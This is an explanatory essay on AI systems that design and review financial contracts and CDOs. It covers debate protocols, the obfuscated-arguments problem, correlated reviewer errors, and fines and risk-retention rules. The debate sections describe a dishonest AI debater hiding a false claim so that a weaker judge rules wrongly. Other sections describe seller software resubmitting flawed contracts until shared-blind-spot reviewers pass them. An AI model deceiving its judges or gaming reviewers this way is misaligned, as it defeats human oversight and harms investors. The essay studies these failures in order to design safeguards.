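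Repair is easier once someone has located the flaw. In an EVMbench experiment, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. The test required the contract's original functions to keep working. Other studies use a weaker standard. *SCPatcher* (2026), for example, counts a repair as successful if an automatic code checker no longer finds the flaw, and notes that this doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

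### Debate before a weaker judge

A regulator may not be able to tell whether an AI reviewer's warning is right. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides the narrow point they end up disagreeing on.

Suppose a company sells bonds backed by 10,000 car loans. It also collects the borrowers' payments, for which it can earn a $2 million bonus. The contract is 300 pages long. The company's AI claims that the company can't take the bonus while more than 5% of the borrowers are in default.

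The regulator's AI disputes this and describes a case in which 600 borrowers have stopped paying and the company still gets its bonus. The seller's AI points to clause 14, which allows the bonus only if the default rate is below 5%, and 600 borrowers would make it 6%. The regulator's AI answers that the definition of "default" on page 212 leaves out any loan whose due date the company has extended. By extending 200 of the 600 loans, the company could bring the official rate down to 4%. The seller's AI replies that the exception covers only extensions granted before the bonds went on sale.

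The judge can now settle the dispute by reading one definition. If the exception has no such time limit, the regulator's AI wins, and the judge has found the flaw without reading the other 299 pages.

This narrowing can make very long arguments manageable. If an argument has a million steps and the reviewer can always tell which half contains the mistake, 20 halvings are enough to find the step with the mistake. Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes the games used to price compound options. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power.

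### Mistakes that neither side can locate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split a false claim into smaller claims so that neither side can find the false one. Barnes identified this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

Their example uses factoring. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both sides can use a fast test to see that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number.

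If the honest debater guesses, it has a one in ten chance of choosing the right range. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten, and the honest debater has to guess again. The chance of guessing right three times is one in a thousand, so the judge will almost certainly examine a range with no factor in it and rule for the wrong side.

A seller's AI could defend a rigged CDO portfolio in the same way. It would claim that no group of products shares too many asset classes, then divide the possible groups into batches and make the same claim about each. The regulator's AI might have good evidence of a trap, such as a high count of four-cycles, but be unable to name the products in it. If the trap is too small for any feasible test to detect, the regulator's AI is worse off than the honest debater in the factoring example, because it can't tell that a trap exists.

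### Two replies to the problem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed a method called doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of work. For instance, the seller's AI could write out every step in calculating a CDO's payments after 15 defaults. The regulator's AI would repeat the calculation and point to the first step that differed, and the judge would check that step.

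The method requires a complete argument short enough to write out. A seller who claims that a large portfolio contains no trap probably has no such argument, for the same reason that there is probably no short certificate.

The later method, prover-estimator debate, still splits claims into smaller ones but gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover (here the seller's AI) splits its claim, and the estimator (the regulator's AI) says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

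In the factoring example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the ten claims is false and assign each a 90% chance of being true. This rejects the main claim without locating the factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can, on average, compete with the prover using not much more computation. In the proof, the estimator can consult the prover's system while calculating its probabilities. A regulator might therefore need access to the seller's AI, which sellers may resist.

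The guarantee for honest provers also requires that the prover can answer every smaller question in its argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority, then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But for the claim that none of a contract's 1,000 clauses contains a loophole, ρ is 1,000. Even if each clause has only a 0.1% chance of containing a loophole, it could be certain that at least one clause does.

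The method works badly for a contract that is safe only if every clause is safe. If the prover has no stable argument, the method rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Buyers would miss some good contracts, but obfuscation would not make a bad one pass. A seller could help by adding a clause that limits the buyer's losses whatever the other clauses do. The contract's safety would then depend mainly on that clause.

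The theory is still changing. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have produced some encouraging results on standard question sets, which are much simpler than a securitisation.

### When the designer and reviewer share blind spots

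A seller and a regulator may use the same AI model, or models with similar training, to design and review a contract. If the seller's model misses a flaw, the regulator's model may miss it for the same reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models have more mistakes in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable reviewer may therefore miss fewer flaws in a contract but be less useful as a second opinion, because other capable models are more likely to miss the same flaws.

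Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of AI judges. The ten judges they tested therefore carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for this equivalent number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, any number of judges with this correlation would carry less information than five independent ones.

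Suppose a regulator has two reviewers that each miss 10% of flawed contracts. A dishonest seller has copies of both and keeps generating flawed contracts until one passes.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Flawed contracts that both miss | Average attempts before one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 35 |
| 1 (identical reviewers) | 10% | 10 |

Independence helps, but a seller's software can easily make 100 attempts to get a contract through review. The regulator would gain more by keeping its exact models and instructions secret and limiting how often a seller can resubmit a contract.

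Using a different kind of AI may not provide much independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of AI judge and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places. Questioning a reviewer in several ways can expose a mistake if the answers contradict each other. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent mistake will produce no contradiction.

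Ordinary software is a more independent check than an AI reviewer. *SmartEval* (2026) compared an AI auditor of smart contracts with Slither, a program that applies fixed rules. When the auditor reported a type of flaw, Slither reported the same type 79.4% of the time. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because Slither initially found an average of 6.4 issues per contract. The comparison also can't reveal flaws that both missed. A regulator can similarly check CDOs using the four-cycle count, which doesn't depend on any AI model's judgement.

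Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions and grading tasks, so nobody knows how strongly reviewers' mistakes correlate on financial contracts.

### Bounties and planted flaws

A bounty would attract people with different tools and ideas. Smart-contract projects already hold contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws within a fixed period, and the 120 flaws in EVMbench come from such contests. Bounties would suit CDO traps especially well because anyone who finds one can prove it by counting links, so the regulator wouldn't have to trust the finder or the finder's AI. But a trader who found a trap might earn more by keeping quiet and betting against the products, so the bounty would have to be large.

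A regulator could also mix contracts with known flaws into those it sends its reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for measuring accuracy and finding shared mistakes. If a reviewer catches all 100 of 100 planted flaws, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 3% of such flaws. The set should also include sound contracts to measure false alarms. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) similarly tests reviewers on flawed programs and corrected versions of them.

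For portfolios, the regulator could plant traps of different sizes and record the size at which its reviewers begin to miss them. This would give it a practical detection limit for its tools.

However, the planted flaws have to resemble the real ones. Shin trained a small model on clauses with 26 kinds of planted problem, such as unlimited liability for one side. The model's score on the official checklists hardly changed, because the checklists emphasised other risks. A reviewer might likewise catch every flaw the regulator thought of planting and miss one that only the seller's software had found.

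### Supervisors' own AI tools

Financial supervisors were adopting AI in late 2026, mainly to watch markets and handle cases. Agencies were using it to monitor firms' exposures and communications, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026). The chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates many derivatives, said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

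The UK's Financial Conduct Authority was considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* describes a draft speech for October 22 in which the regulator's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said human specialists would still make the difficult judgements. European supervisors were also reconsidering how they work. Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reports that, at a conference in Paris, executives from the EU's markets and anti-money-laundering authorities discussed their plans for AI and the obstacles.

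Monitoring messages could help a regulator catch another case like Abacus, but even a regulator with a better AI model would need a seller's full asset lists to search for a trap.

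## Retained risk, fines and liability after the sale

A regulator that can't find a defect before the sale can still try to make the defect unprofitable for the seller. It could fine the seller if someone later finds a cluster of bad assets, or require the seller to keep a stake that loses value along with the buyers' investments. Fines work only if someone can prove what the seller did, which is easier for some kinds of bad asset than for others.

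### What the outcomes reveal

In the basic tampering model every lemon defaults, so a trap is easy to find once all the loans have paid or defaulted. In the earlier portfolio with a million asset classes, the chance that all 100 assets in a good class default is about 1 in 10^30. An investigator can therefore identify the lemon classes as those in which every asset defaulted, then count the lemons in each product.

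Lemons that merely default more often are harder to pick out. In an example from *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the default rates of good classes are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and those of bad classes between 0.5 and 0.8. Bad assets default 65% of the time on average and good ones 50%, so the bad ones still damage a product. But half of the good classes also have rates above 0.5. If 1% of the million classes are bad, about 505,000 classes have rates above 0.5, and only 10,000 of those are bad. The outcomes rule out the classes with rates below 0.5 but don't separate the bad classes from the good ones that remain.

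Arora and colleagues prove that ruling out half of the classes doesn't make an infeasible search feasible. Suppose a program could find the trap using the outcomes. Someone with an unsold portfolio could add an equal number of made-up classes, link the products to them at random, and label the made-up classes "low default" and the original ones "high default". The result would look like a portfolio with known outcomes, so the program would find the trap and solve the original problem without any real outcomes.

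The proof uses a different model, in which the number of assets varies randomly from product to product. In that model, the presence of a trap is easy to detect because it adds extra assets to some products. The theorem therefore concerns only locating the trap, and it assumes that this was infeasible before the sale. Arora and colleagues have no proof for the standard model, where all products are the same size, but they call it plausible that the trap stays hidden if the safety margin is narrow enough for many honest products to fail too.

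Weaker lemons also have a drawback for the seller, who needs more of them. A lemon that always defaults adds 0.5 to a product's average number of defaults, while one from the example adds only 0.15, so adding the same 300 defaults takes 2,000 weak lemons per product instead of 600. Two trapped products would then share about 465 classes, compared with about 100 for two honest ones. In a portfolio of this size, a buyer could therefore find the trap before the sale by comparing products in pairs, even if the lemons were weak enough to hide it afterwards.

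### Fines for hidden clusters

Arora and colleagues discuss a contract clause that makes the seller pay a huge fine if anyone ever finds a cluster denser than chance would produce. They object that a buyer could find an accidental cluster, by luck or by spending heavily on computing, and collect the fine from an honest seller.

Replacing the fine with a refund of the price causes a different problem, because whoever knows about the cluster can wait to see how the product performs before revealing it. Suppose a product costs $950 and has a 95% chance of paying $1,000 and a 5% chance of paying nothing. A buyer who has found a cluster can keep quiet if the product pays and demand the $950 back if it doesn't, which raises the buyer's expected payoff from $950 to $997.50. If the clause cancels the sale automatically, a seller who knows about the cluster can reveal it just before the product pays,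 refund the $950 and keep the $1,000.

The right fine depends on how well investigators can tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. Suppose the seller gains $1 million at buyers' expense from each failed product in the portfolio, and a regulator fines any seller whose portfolio has a suspiciously high four-cycle count. To deter cheating, dishonest sellers must pay more in fines on average than honest ones, and the difference must be at least as large as the seller's gain from the trap.

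| Trapped products | Seller's gain | Chance of a fine if dishonest | Chance of a fine if honest | Fine needed | Average cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $19 million | 55% | 45% | $190 million | $86 million |
| 50 | $35 million | 66% | 34% | $113 million | $39 million |
| 100 | $72 million | 95% | 5% | $80 million | $4 million |

Deterring the smallest trap would cost an honest seller more than four times what a dishonest one could gain. The regulator could set a stricter cut-off that spared 99% of honest sellers, but the fine would then have to exceed $2 billion, which few sellers could pay.

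A regulator could instead base the payment on how the assets performed. Once the outcomes are known, a program can shuffle the same loans among the products many times and calculate how many products would have failed on average. If more actually failed, the seller pays the buyers the difference, and if fewer failed, the buyers pay the seller. With the 100-product trap, about 300 products fail instead of 228, so the seller returns about $72 million, which is what the trap earned.

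Nobody would have to find the cluster or prove that the seller intended it. A seller with an accidental cluster would repay only what the cluster had earned, and nobody could profit by choosing when to reveal the cluster. The effect of a recession would largely cancel out, because the shuffled portfolios contain the same defaults as the real one.

This scheme still needs a complete list of products, and the payment might come decades after the sale, when the seller may no longer exist. Chance alone would typically move about $15 million one way or the other. The program would also have to allow for legitimate groupings, such as products made without Florida loans at a buyer's request.

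Regulators can fine careless buyers too. The European Commission proposed penalties for institutional investors that fail to check the deals they buy. Walkers' *Council and Parliament publications on amendments to EU securitisation framework* (2026) reports that the EU Council rejected the idea, while a parliamentary draft kept the penalties but capped them at twice the amount invested. Walkers' *EU Securitisation Review* (2026) reported that negotiators had still not agreed in July. Such penalties might persuade a pension fund to run the tests that exist, but they can't get it to run a test that is computationally infeasible.

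### The 5% rules

After the 2008 crisis, the United States and the EU required sellers to keep at least 5% of the risk in the deals they create. Under the US rule, *Credit Risk Retention* (eCFR, 2014), a seller can keep 5% of every tranche, a first-loss stake worth 5% of the whole deal, or a mixture. The rule has applied to home loans since December 2015 and to other assets since December 2016.

*Article 6 Risk retention*, from the EU markets regulator ESMA, sets out the European version. It allows the same two basic forms and others, such as keeping a randomly chosen 5% of the loans. Sellers may not hedge the stake they keep. According to Simpson Thacher, EU institutional investors may buy only deals that meet both the retention rule and the reporting rules.

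In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, exempted managers of open-market collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) from the risk-retention rule. These funds buy large company loans on the open market, usually 100 to 250 of them. The managers choose the loans but never own them, so the judges concluded they had no risk to "retain". Regulators objected that other sellers could avoid the rule by hiring an outside manager to pick loans. The judges thought this unlikely and added that any loophole came from the statute. In April 2026 the OCC, a US bank regulator, proposed deleting a special CLO retention option that the ruling had made irrelevant, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes amendments to public welfare investment, credit risk retention, and nondiscrimination* (2026).

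By the same reasoning, a company that sells contract-design software would probably not have to keep a stake, even if its software determined where every loan went. The bank that owned the loans would still have to keep one.

Several studies suggest that retention improves loans. Furfine (2018) compared the change in US commercial mortgages subject to the rule with the change in other mortgages. Under the rule, lenders made smaller loans relative to the property's value, and borrowers had more income to cover their payments but paid markedly higher interest rates. Furfine found that fewer of these loans later went bad. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* likewise found a lower probability of default, along with slower growth in lending.

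*The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020) analyzes 24 million quarterly observations of European home loans. Banks that retained a stake updated borrowers' ratings more often, and more of their troubled loans recovered. The improvement therefore came partly from how banks managed loans they had already made.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. HousingWire's *SF Fed says even modest risk retention will reduce MBS losses* describes a study of older US mortgage deals that found losses were about half as large when the lender had at least an affiliated interest in the loans' performance. But lenders with better loans may have been more willing to keep a stake. *Skin-in-the-Game in ABS Transactions* (Krahnen and Wilde, 2021) found that the EU minimum made no difference to most deals, because it did not determine how much the sellers kept.

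A large stake can also give a seller new reasons to act against buyers. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examines deals backed by commercial property loans in which sellers kept all the riskiest tranches. Some of these sellers also managed the loans. They handled troubled loans in ways that made the deals less likely to fail certain tests. Failing would have diverted cash from the sellers' tranches to other investors. They also bought bad loans back at full price, which helped investors but left the sellers with the losses.

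None of this evidence shows how sellers distributed the loans among their products.

### Which 5% the seller keeps

A seller who keeps the junior tranches still profits from a trap, because those tranches receive whatever the senior investors lose. A seller who keeps the same share of every tranche of every product receives that share of the assets' total payout, which doesn't change when the lemons are moved.

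The earlier example with one-sixth of the products trapped shows the difference. The figures are the seller's average income per product, measured in asset payments.

| What the seller keeps | Lemons spread evenly | Lemons packed into traps | Gain from packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole junior tranche | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| 5% of every tranche | 247.5 | 247.5 | 0 |
| 5% of the senior tranche and the whole junior tranche | 342.5 | 366.25 | 23.75 |

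An equal share removes the motive completely, but only if the seller sells the rest of the junior tranche. In the last row, the seller meets the 5% requirement but still keeps 95% of the gain. To prevent this, a regulator would have to ban sellers from keeping extra junior tranches, which the current minimums don't do. For binary CDOs, the ban would also have to cover the leftover cash that the seller normally keeps.

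The seller could restore the motive by betting against its own products. For deals closed since June 2025, an SEC rule bars the firms that put a deal together from making such bets until a year after the sale, with exceptions for activities such as hedging. But many of the loans last much longer than a year.

An equal share also gives the seller less reason to make good loans than a first-loss stake does. When one more loan defaults in a healthy pool, a seller that holds the whole junior tranche loses the full payment, but a seller that holds 5% of every tranche loses only 5% of it. Regulators may therefore want first-loss stakes from lenders that sell one deal a year and equal shares from banks that sell thousands of products. Neither kind of stake would stop software from creating a cluster by accident.

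### Defects that nobody knew about

Liability for fraud usually depends on what the seller knew. Under the main US anti-fraud rule for securities, investors must show that the seller meant to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless. The SEC can bring some cases for negligence, and an issuer is liable for false statements in a registered offering even if it believed them.

In the tampering model, though, everything the seller says can be true. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can sue over silence under the main rule only if the silence makes another statement misleading. A seller who claimed to have assigned loans at random would therefore be taking a legal risk, but one who listed every asset without saying how it had arranged them might not be.

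According to ESMA, EU law also bars a seller from picking loans to sell so that they lose more than comparable loans it keeps, measured over up to four years. Regulators must penalise the seller if the sold loans do significantly worse and the seller intended this. But in a trapped product with 600 lemons, 53% of the assets default, compared with 50.5% across the portfolio. A regulator might not consider that gap significant, although it makes the product almost certain to fail.

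A seller who told an AI system to hide a flaw has committed ordinary fraud, and the instruction is evidence of it. If the system found the flaw while maximising profit, a court might call the seller reckless for ignoring simulations on its own computers. If neither the seller nor anyone else knew, there is no intent to prove. This gives sellers a reason to avoid examining what their software produces.

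A Singapore case shows how courts might look for knowledge behind a computer's decisions. In 2017, after a fault on an exchange, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when the program was written up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer hadn't known of the other traders' mistake, so the mistake did not cancel the trades. That approach suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a system that discovered a contract term during its own search.

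A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. An investor suing for fraud still has to prove intent.

### Strict liability, registration and approval

Under strict liability, the seller pays for a defect whether or not anyone knew about it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not investment losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

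Applying strict liability to financial contracts would require a definition of a defect. If sellers had to cover every loss, buyers would bear no risk, and banks might have little reason to sell the loans. Making sellers pay only for losses caused by how they distributed the loans among contracts, as in the shuffling scheme, would avoid this problem and give them a reason to search for accidental clusters. When that search is infeasible, however, sellers could only charge more or stop selling.

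Registering designers would make clear who is responsible. Since 2017, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has required the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to register. A similar rule for contract-design software could require a named person to keep the search logs and explain how they tested the results. Existing AI rules mostly don't cover this work. The EU's AI Act treats software that scores individual borrowers as high-risk, but not software that designs securities. US regulators updated their guidance on how banks manage models in April 2026, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026).

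Some critics of derivatives want regulators to approve each product before anyone can sell it, as they do with drugs. Opponents say this would harm markets. In 2013 the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed an agency that would approve products used mainly for insurance and reject those used mainly for gambling. US futures exchanges needed approval for new contracts until 2000, when Congress let them certify most contracts themselves.

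Regulators today more often intervene after a product is on sale. In 2018, for example, ESMA temporarily banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices. Outside firms can check whether a securitisation qualifies for the EU's STS label. According to EUbusiness, the October 2026 agreement would put these firms under EU-level supervision.

An approval agency would face the same computational limits as a buyer. A seller's software can redesign a contract until it passes a fixed set of scenarios, whereas a drug company can't redesign a patient's body to pass a trial. Approving products one at a time would also miss any cluster spread across them. The agency could reject contracts that came without a proof of certain properties, or whose assets the seller had not assigned by a public random draw. Its approval might still make buyers less careful,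 as AAA ratings did before 2008, and help sellers defend themselves in court when a product failed.
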